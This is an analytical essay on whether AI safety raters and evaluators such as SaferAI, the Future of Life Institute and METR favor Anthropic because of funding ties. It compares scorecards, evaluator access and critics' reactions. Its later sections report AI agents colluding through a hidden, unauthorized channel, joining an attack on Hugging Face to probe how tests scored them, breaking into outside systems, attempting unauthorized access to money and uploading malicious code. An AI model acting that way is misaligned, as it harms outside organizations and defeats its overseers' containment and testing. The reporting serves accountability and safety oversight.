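SaferAI's published scores can't settle this, because the December edition graded the May 2025 version of the RSP. Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. If SaferAI's score for the new policy went up too, its line-by-line reasoning should at least show why.

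The two organizations' agreement about Anthropic is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The institute uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI for its safety-framework domain, though its own panel does the grading. It also uses benchmarks selected by CAIS, another Tallinn grantee, and a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch.

AI Lab Watch is a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who last updated it in September 2025. In a copy from July 2025, Anthropic scored 35% on sharing information about risks and OpenAI scored 32%. On planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind led with 26%, while Anthropic scored 14% and OpenAI scored zero. These scores are old and come from one person's project, so they add little to the comparison now.

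### SaferAI's downgrades and its adviser from Anthropic

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI downgraded Anthropic three times, but the scores it lists fell only twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to roughly 1.7 on a five-point scale. Only one of those falls looks like a judgment that Anthropic's policy had got worse. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than three downgrades would be that SaferAI has done little to protect its main funder's investment.

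Longterm Wiki's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a weak source, places the drop from 2.2 to 1.9 after Anthropic updated its RSP in October 2024. SaferAI gave both grades on the same scale, so the drop looks like a real downgrade.

The 1.7 is converted from a later scale (34% of 5). SaferAI had also changed what it graded. In 2024 it considered everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models, while in 2025 it considered only the framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of open-ended red-teaming, which Anthropic described in 2022 and in which testers look for harmful behavior without a fixed list of what to find. The researchers say it is unclear whether a practice like this deserves credit if the current framework leaves it out. A company that has published a lot of research could therefore lose points even if its conduct stayed the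 same.

The third downgrade may be the drop from 35% in July 2025 to 34% that December. Meta also lost a point between those rounds and xAI lost two, so the drop is weak evidence of SaferAI's attitude to Anthropic. But the public message in July was blunt. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) summarized it as finding that AI companies were nowhere near strong risk management, "even the ones touting AI safety like Anthropic".

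*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also says an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on its technical projects, including the ratings method. The essay doesn't name the researcher and is the only source for the claim. If it's true, the adviser could help Anthropic without directly changing any scores, by telling SaferAI which criteria seem sensible or telling Anthropic which ones are coming.

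SaferAI has disclosed a closer tie to another company it rates. It contributed to the safety framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, and then scored that framework at 24%, which put G42 third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI may have helped G42 write a better policy, but a company that knows what a rater wants can also word its policy to score well. An adviser at Anthropic could give Anthropic the same advantage less visibly.

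### Raters with weaker ties

University researchers produced the comparison that comes closest to being independent of Anthropic's backers. Universities have many donors, so the researchers may still have some ties to those backers, though weaker ones.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades how much 13 companies disclose about their models. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, chose 100 indicators worth one point each, such as whether a company reveals its training data or protects whistleblowers. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Every company saw its draft scores and could reply before publication, and the replies raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

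The scoring had quirks that affect the comparison. OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote their own disclosure reports. Anthropic submitted one for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its report. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, which should have helped OpenAI. The researchers also searched for evidence about companies, including Anthropic, with a tool built on Anthropic's Claude, which could have helped Anthropic, though people reviewed what the tool found. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google after the team finalized the scores. The paper discloses this and says that a colleague reviewed his work.

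IBM came first with 95 points, followed by two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, and xAI tied for last with 14. Anthropic appears to have come fourth. The paper lists it first among seven companies that scored between 26 and 46, and the list seems to run from highest to lowest.

On that reading, Anthropic scored 46 and led OpenAI by 6 to 14 points, a range that follows from the published averages. The seven companies averaged 36, and the bottom three (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30. Allowing for rounding, that leaves 112 to 120 points for Google, Amazon and OpenAI together. OpenAI ranks lowest of these three, so it scored at most 40. It also scored at least as high as DeepSeek, which has at least 32. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on others too. OpenAI was ahead on only two indicators, which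 concern rewards for finding flaws and the deletion of user data.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored Anthropic slightly below OpenAI. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made promises to the White House about testing, security and public reporting. The researchers broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator, and they don't describe any stage at which companies responded. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%, against an average of 53%. xAI received no score because it hadn't made the promises.

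OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, which is more than seven per company, so the companies could easily have tied. This study also isn't independent of the transparency index, because Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

The table compares the latest scores from each rater. Gaps are in points out of 100. The Future of Life Institute's gap of 0.38 is converted from its 4.3-point scale.

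| Rater | Tie to Anthropic's backers | Anthropic's rank | Gap to the nearest of the other four companies | Gap to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded it | 1st of 9 | 9 ahead of OpenAI | 9 ahead |
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | Tallinn is the main funder | 1st of 12 | 1 ahead of OpenAI | 1 ahead |
| Wan and colleagues | Weaker | 4th of 13, ahead of the other four | 0 to 8 ahead of Google | 6 to 14 ahead |
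| Wang and colleagues | Weaker | 2nd of 16 | 3 behind OpenAI, 3 ahead of Google | 3 behind |

Anthropic's average lead over OpenAI is about 5 points among the linked raters and somewhere between 1 and 5 among the others. Linked raters may therefore favor Anthropic by up to 4 points, or not at all. The two raters in each pair differ by much more than 4 points. With four raters who measure different things, a modest bias could go unnoticed, but the scorecards show no large one.

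The size of Anthropic's lead doesn't match the amount of funding either. SaferAI depends on Tallinn far more than the Future of Life Institute does, but it gives Anthropic a much smaller lead. We would expect the opposite if the accusation were true, although a comparison of two organizations is thin evidence.

The 2024 grades fit the accusation better. OpenAI lost 14 points on the Stanford index between 2024 and 2025 while Anthropic lost 5, so in 2024 Anthropic must have been between 3 points behind OpenAI and 5 points ahead. Later that year the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C and every rival a D+ or lower, a gap of at least two grade steps. Comparing the two scorecards would have given a critic reason for suspicion, even though the first graded disclosure and the second graded safety practices more broadly.

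The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI has since narrowed to a single grade step on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard and widened on the Stanford researchers' scorecard. Anthropic became far more valuable over the same period, so if raters linked to its backers were grading it higher because of the backers' shares, its lead on those raters' scorecards should have grown.

### Criteria that could favor Anthropic

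A rater can score every company fairly and still favor one of them through its choice of criteria. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) calls Anthropic's responsible scaling policy "the original example" of its kind, and other companies wrote theirs later. A scorecard that rewards such policies may be measuring how closely each company resembles Anthropic.

One of SaferAI's criteria shows how this could happen. SaferAI checks whether a company has an executive risk officer, a senior person responsible for managing risk. The median score is 0%, and only Anthropic documents a similar post. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's first RSP already committed it to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. If SaferAI took the idea from Anthropic, the criterion gives Anthropic points for following its own practice.

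SaferAI's researchers answer that they deliberately took their standards from older high-risk industries, where independent oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, rather than from what AI companies do now. Banks, for example, had chief risk officers long before Anthropic existed. The researchers say these standards are why even the best company scores only 34%.

This reply explains where the criterion came from, but not fully why it was included or given its weight, since aviation, nuclear power and banking offer many more practices than 65. Stelling and colleagues also concede that they check whether a framework describes a process, not how well the process works, so a company could earn more credit for a powerless risk officer mentioned in its policy than for a powerful one the policy leaves out.

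SaferAI's ranking is close enough for one such choice to decide it. OpenAI beats Anthropic by 6 points on identifying risks and by 7 on analyzing them. Anthropic beats OpenAI by 3 points on treating risks and by 14 on governance, 49% to 35%. Each dimension counts for a quarter, so Anthropic's overall lead is

(3 + 14 − 6 − 7) ÷ 4 = 1 point.

Suppose that the risk-officer criterion makes up a fraction *w* of the governance score, that Anthropic gets 75% on it, and that OpenAI gets nothing. If SaferAI dropped the criterion and scaled up the others to fill its place, the governance gap would become

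(14 − 75*w*) ÷ (1 − *w*).

Anthropic stays ahead only if this gap is above 10, which requires *w* to be below 4/65, or about 6%. That is also the average criterion's share of its dimension, since 65 criteria are spread over four dimensions. On these assumed numbers, removing one average criterion would leave the two companies exactly level. The real weight and scores may differ, but little can be concluded from Anthropic's first place on SaferAI's list, and the same would be true of a second place.

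Other choices by SaferAI worked against Anthropic. SaferAI stopped counting published research, which Anthropic produces a lot of, partly because larger companies publish more and could gain an unfair advantage. It also gave equal weight to the two dimensions where OpenAI leads. A rater that wanted Anthropic to win could easily have designed a more favorable test.

The Future of Life Institute's ranking depends less on governance. Governance is also where Anthropic most outscores OpenAI on that scorecard, with a B against a C, but without it the remaining letter grades would still put Anthropic ahead by about a third of a grade point. Anthropic also leads on current harms and information sharing. The Stanford researchers, using their own criteria, likewise found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on information sharing.

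Wang and colleagues had the least freedom to bias the criteria, because they took every indicator word for word from the White House commitments. Anthropic came second in their study. That fits the idea that raters who choose their own criteria tend to score Anthropic higher, but the evidence is weak because only one indicator out of 30 separated Anthropic from OpenAI.

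## Checking the evaluators that work inside the companies

Scorecards mostly grade companies on what they disclose. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that a company allows to test its models or examine its safety practices, so they can see some of what it keeps private. They may test a model before its release, read its logs or interview the people who built it. Some review the company's risk report, in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR, the nonprofit that Bass accuses of being on Anthropic's payroll, has done all of this.

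Evaluators depend on companies for access even when they take no money from them. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but only its developer can share unreleased models and training records or let its employees talk to evaluators. METR used to get this access through informal pilots, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as acknowledging that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

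METR now has a formal arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

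Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the first level study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, but the evaluators can object publicly. The third level, which only METR has, adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic that would remain under any rule about donations.

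Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who examines them. But Anthropic has one body that could order a review without management's approval, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report.

Even a government can't count on access to a company's models. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

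Fear of losing access could make evaluators go easier on every company. It would make them go easier on Anthropic than on its rivals only if they had more to lose at Anthropic. METR may well have had more to lose there since October 2026, because Anthropic now gives it a depth of access that few evaluators have ever had.

### Bass's chain of money

Bass's argument connects Moskovitz's Anthropic shares to METR through Good Ventures and then Coefficient Giving, but the evidence gets weaker at each step.

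Moskovitz has confirmed the first link by saying that the shares are in his foundation. Bass also claims that they make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, but the public figures don't establish that. Bass values the shares at more than $7.7 billion, which matches the largest stake Forbes thought possible. Even at that value, they would be about 43% of the total if the foundation's $10.1 billion in reported assets doesn't include them.

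Good Ventures does pay for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, though no evidence yet ties any of them to Anthropic shares.

The link to METR is the weakest. The only payment with a known amount is Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to METR's parent organization, and METR says a firewall separated that grant from its own work. The grant is also four years old and equals about 2% of METR's $71 million in recent commitments. Bass alleges that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving still support METR, but Protos relayed his account without checking it, and the amount is unknown, so it is unclear whether losing the money would affect METR.

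Bass also argues that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. That is hard to believe of the Pew Charitable Trusts or the Packard Foundation, which METR names as donors, and Good Ventures would still have its billions from Facebook.

### METR's rules and their gaps

METR doesn't accept payment for assessing AI companies' risks, according to its *Featured Research*. Protos reports that METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company. METR also says it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it has failed to remove.

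METR's rule on donations from AI companies' employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts came to less than half of its funding. By tightening the rule, METR has given up direct access to the billions that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity, so it has much less reason to be tactful about Anthropic.

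The present wording on METR's website still leaves two gaps. An employee could give to Coefficient Giving or a pooled fund without naming a recipient, and if the fund then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the gift. Someone who has left Anthropic but kept the shares could also give, because they are no longer an employee. METR may refuse such money in practice, but the wording doesn't require it to.

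METR still gets free use of the companies' models. Barnes was right to list this among METR's conflicting incentives, because a company could withdraw access after a harsh report. But OpenAI and xAI have also provided free access, so it gives METR little reason to favor Anthropic over them.

Other research groups do take money from AI companies. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists Google as a funder. FAR.AI, which does paid consulting for developers, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what share of its revenue comes from that work. It also says it won't withhold findings to spare a particular company competitive harm. METR has accepted less freedom than FAR.AI claims, since it has let Anthropic redact commercially sensitive evidence, so refusing a company's money doesn't necessarily keep the company from influencing what an evaluator publishes.

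*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a stronger case against METR than Bass does, and that case hardly depends on Moskovitz. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

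The staffing complaint has some merit. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so the six people at Anthropic are a large part of the organization. The list also includes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate OpenAI while he was chief scientist at Redwood, which depends heavily on grants from Coefficient Giving. People move easily between these groups, and they may bring friendships and assumptions that no donation policy covers. But METR's disclosure concerns AI companies in general. The ties to Anthropic would explain leniency towards it in particular only if they were closer than the ties to OpenAI. Gyges suggests they are, but the disclosure doesn't show this.

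By Anthropic's own standard, an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial requirements, but the operational one is harder to meet for people who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's published work gives a more direct test than its funding. The table lists its main assessments of Anthropic since late 2025.

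| Published | Subject | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 commit sabotage | Agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | The same risk for Claude Opus 4.6 | Evidence generally clear, with some analysis missing |
| May 2026 | The risk from models that automate research | Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion |
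| October 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Questioned the methods but affirmed that risk was low |
| November 2026 | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Progress about twice as fast as before, with no significant bottleneck in sight |

The first of these, by METR (2025), examined a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking harmful actions of their own. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public was missing. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic changed its report during that review, and METR published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Readers can use these to check whether METR softened its criticism.

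The May verdict was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The quotation is from the updated version, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be low, which is a serious fault in a report meant to justify the company's confidence, even though METR didn't claim that the risk was high.

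thezvi summarizes METR's October review as questioning Anthropic's methods while affirming that the risk was low. That result does little to distinguish bias from honest judgment. METR could have been protecting Anthropic on the most important question, but a careful evaluator would reach the same verdict if Anthropic had argued badly for something true.

### The November report and its missing evidence

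METR's most consequential work on Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026, two weeks before the company's listing. Over 11 weeks, its staff studied internal data and interviewed researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the change and attributed most of it to AI. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews,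 and people often misjudge their own productivity.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further in public, writing that, by her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). One would not expect someone trying to protect the share price to say this publicly days before the listing.

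But the report is weaker evidence of METR's toughness than it appears, because investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. Bass would even expect alarming reports, since he believes that talk of danger advertises the product. Cotra's remark is harder to explain that way, because it raises the question of whether Anthropic is meeting its own safety policy.

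Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence. METR's account appears in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a reprint on uncutnews.ch, an otherwise weak site. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they relied on redacted material. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed much of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

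Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this criticism in part. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. That argument is reasonable, but the redactions also suit Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much was removed for each reason. They have to trust METR, so Gyges' doubts about friendships and shared offices matter more for this report than for one whose evidence is public.

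METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* depended less on trust. It assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The November report was more heavily redacted, but it also dealt with more sensitive matters. Anthropic's newer arrangement allows only narrowly defined redactions, which should make future reports easier to check.

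### Comparing the two sets of incidents

METR has published less about OpenAI. In October 2025, the same month as its first review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR summarized its recommendations for OpenAI's safety tests of the gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's response. It also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November release, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). This work was routine, much like METR's early reviews of Anthropic.

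METR's most serious report on OpenAI followed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate had exchanged messages through an unauthorized board, which TNW described as hidden, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. METR has published nothing about Anthropic that describes misbehavior on this scale.

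Anthropic had four incidents of its own in which its models got into other organizations' systems during security tests. A setup mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic found three of the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test sessions, and the fourth only after realizing that it had missed some sessions. Anthropic then engaged METR for eight weeks, with an option to extend if both sides agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it.

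On paper, METR got more time at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and broad access. The initial eight weeks ended in early November, but METR doesn't seem to have published its findings. The OpenAI report was out within about six weeks of the breach. Someone who suspects METR of protecting Anthropic could fairly point to the delay, especially with a stock market listing in between. But a wider inquiry takes longer, and METR was producing its November report on Anthropic over much the same weeks.

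The two inquiries also covered different kinds of incidents. OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents working together, while Anthropic's involved separate failures by individual models, so a fair evaluator could write a more alarming report about OpenAI. If METR described similar mistakes, such as poor isolation of tests or slow detection, more gently when Anthropic made them, that would count against METR, but no one can check this until both reports are public.

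Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic now says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or its own practices, according to CNA. METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that they disclose any limits on access.

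### A state-funded comparison

The UK AI Security Institute gets its money from the British government, so its budget shouldn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. In an August 2026 report, it counted 19 actions that AI models took without permission and attributed 17 of them to an Anthropic model.

Most of the problems the state evaluator found were in an Anthropic model, while METR's most alarming incident report is about OpenAI. That is what one would expect if lab-linked money made METR lenient towards Anthropic.

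But the meaning of 17 out of 19 depends on the Anthropic model's share of the tests. If it accounted for 89% of them, it misbehaved no more often than the others. If it accounted for half, and each action was independent, chance alone would give it 17 or more of the 19 about once in 2,700 times. At 70%, that would happen about once in 20 times. The actions may not have been independent, though, because one flaw in a test can produce the same misbehavior repeatedly.

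The institute counted what models did, while METR mostly judges whether a company's arguments about risk are sound. A model can behave badly in one set of tests even if its developer is right that the chance of catastrophe is low. The institute also isn't wholly separate from METR, which names it as a donor and a partner.

METR has done five assessments of Anthropic, three of OpenAI alone and one exercise covering four companies, which are too few to reveal a modest bias. But one clear counterexample is enough to answer Bass's strongest claim, that METR cannot risk threatening Anthropic's growth. METR provided one in May, when it said publicly that Anthropic had failed to support a central safety claim. Six months later, Anthropic still let METR publish its conclusion that Anthropic's research was speeding up dangerously fast.

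## Comparing public criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI after similar events

METR has access to Anthropic's internal information only because Anthropic allows it. Most safety groups have no such access to lose, so they can criticize either company freely. Three times since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have done similar things within a year of each other, which allows a comparison of what critics said about each. Much of this criticism happens in posts on X, podcasts and private meetings, so the comparison includes only known statements, and a group missing from it may still have criticized either company.

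### Agreements that kept departing staff quiet

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the promise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, wrote that Anthropic had used similar agreements. Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic that some severance agreements had contained such terms, but that the company had never tied them to shares people had already earned. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June and regretted that some agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them.

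OpenAI's non-disparagement terms were worse than Anthropic's, because departing employees who refused to sign could lose most of their wealth. A fair critic would therefore have been harder on OpenAI. But Anthropic seems to have started removing its own terms only after the press reported on OpenAI's, and its terms got much less coverage.

The best-known demand was an open letter published in June 2024 by current and former employees of several AI companies, most of them from OpenAI. They asked all the leading developers, rather than OpenAI or Anthropic alone, to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risk.

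Habryka's role counts against the accusation. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind his forum, has received grants from Tallinn's fund, but he still publicized an embarrassing practice at a company Tallinn had invested in. This is only one case, from a time when far less money was at stake.

### Weakened safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's RSP. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework and added a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

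Anthropic already had a clause like that, which Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research center GovAI, trace through the versions of the RSP. The 2023 original allowed looser safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

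Version 3 of the RSP, released on 24 February 2026, went further. It dropped Anthropic's statement that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which had implied that it would pause if they didn't. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

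Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so the results were a weak argument for industry-wide action. Second, the American government had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

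Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as not binding.

Overall, Anthropic's change looks more serious than OpenAI's, because OpenAI added an exception to its policy while Anthropic gave up the promise its policy was best known for. An even-handed critic should therefore have been at least as hard on Anthropic in 2026 as on OpenAI in 2025.

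METR responded the same day through Chris Painter, its policy director, who had read an early draft. He told TIME that Anthropic thought it had to "shift into triage mode", since ways of measuring and reducing the danger were falling behind what models can do. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reproduces the remark, and Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) gives the date of the TIME article. In this remark, Painter raised alarm about AI but went easy on Anthropic, because he described a company that can't keep up and didn't mention a broken promise.

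The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which has received money from both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, was harsher. CAIS wrote in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, published between 9 and 28 days after the change, that Anthropic had "repeatedly removed safety commitments". It presented this as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". A funder with Anthropic shares would be very unlikely to want a grantee to write this.

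The newsletter was also gentler because it blamed competition between companies as well as Anthropic, and didn't call on Anthropic to do anything. It noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing highly dangerous models. Its lead story was also fairly sympathetic to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a security risk.

The Future of Life Institute did recommend, in its July 2026 scorecard, that Anthropic reverse the February change. Anthropic hadn't done so by then, although its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that month.

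Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, one of Tallinn's grantees. He wrote that if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy he would "probably feel pretty betrayed right now", and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post, which was not a statement by MIRI. A commenter there looked for an earlier written prediction by Yudkowsky and couldn't find one, though another remembered him making several in front of Anthropic staff at a 2024 conference. In 2024, MIRI published work on why testing AI models can't establish that the models are safe, which undermines the approach behind the RSP but was about policies of this kind in general.

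Among groups that may have no link to Anthropic's backers, AI Now offers the clearest comparison. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, said in remarks the institute reposted that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She called the change a strategic announcement "to show that they're open for business". She questioned Anthropic's sincerity, which the center's newsletter didn't do.

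But Khlaaf was also judging different conduct. She thinks Anthropic's policies have always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as criminals using Claude for fraud. Someone who thought little of the old pledge has less reason to regret its removal and more reason to see the removal as proof that the pledge was never serious. Her colleague Sarah Myers West took the pledge more literally. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she explained it as a promise to stop building if the company could no longer control its systems.

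Williams and Freund were the most forgiving. They wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Still, they made more specific requests than anyone else. They wanted Anthropic to push harder for regulation, commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and require its board to approve the most capable models. They also warned that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". Their article can't count as evidence for either side until GovAI's funding sources are known.

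METR was gentler than CAIS, even though it gets very little of its money from Tallinn. If money from Anthropic's backers explained the difference, METR should have been the harsher of the two. METR's access to Anthropic is a better explanation, since Painter saw the draft before the public did. Another is that METR tries to sound mild about everyone. In a comment on Karnofsky's forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone involved in METR's hiring described its approach as "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade".

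There are fewer comparable responses to OpenAI's rewrite. Within days, Stein-Perlman called the new framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in *AI Lab Watch*. He had reviewed Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite a day after it took effect, under the neutral subtitle "Some reactions". This difference in wording is weak evidence of favoritism, because a subtitle is a poor guide to what an article says.

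Anthropic has since done part of what critics said it would no longer do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered development, and Anthropic can end it when it likes. Still, it would be unfair for a critic to write in December that Anthropic would never pause.

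### AI agents in other organizations' systems

In July 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests, OpenAI's into Hugging Face and Anthropic's into three organizations.

On 4 August, the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered incidents at both companies. It reported that OpenAI's models hacked other companies, exposed the data of another firm's customer, and were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed. It also reported that one of the Claude models tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

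OpenAI's case was worse in most respects. Its models broke through a barrier meant to contain them, and hundreds of agents took part. But Anthropic was much slower to notice its incidents. Some dated back to April and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. A hostile writer could easily have led with this delay, but the newsletter gives the April date without dwelling on it.

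In other respects the newsletter treated the companies alike. Its headline named both, and it concluded that there may be many more such cases "unless AI development is deliberately slowed down". A slowdown would restrain Anthropic as much as OpenAI. The center also didn't put OpenAI's case in a headline sooner than Anthropic's. The previous issue came out only five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and its headline was about other things.

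Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, focused on OpenAI's case. It called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and urged the government to act before a disaster. Brad Carson, who co-founded the group, also leads Public First Action, which accepted $20 million from Anthropic. That is a more direct tie than most grantees have. But the group was addressing the government, and it may have made the statement before Anthropic disclosed anything.

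Politicians who don't depend on safety grants also focused on OpenAI. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, who wrote that the escape of an OpenAI model "should scare the hell out of everyone" and didn't mention Anthropic, though he may have written this before Anthropic's disclosure. The Washington Post's editorial board, however, discussed both companies' incidents and objected to the word "escape". Critics could find the Hugging Face attack more newsworthy without having a grant from Moskovitz.

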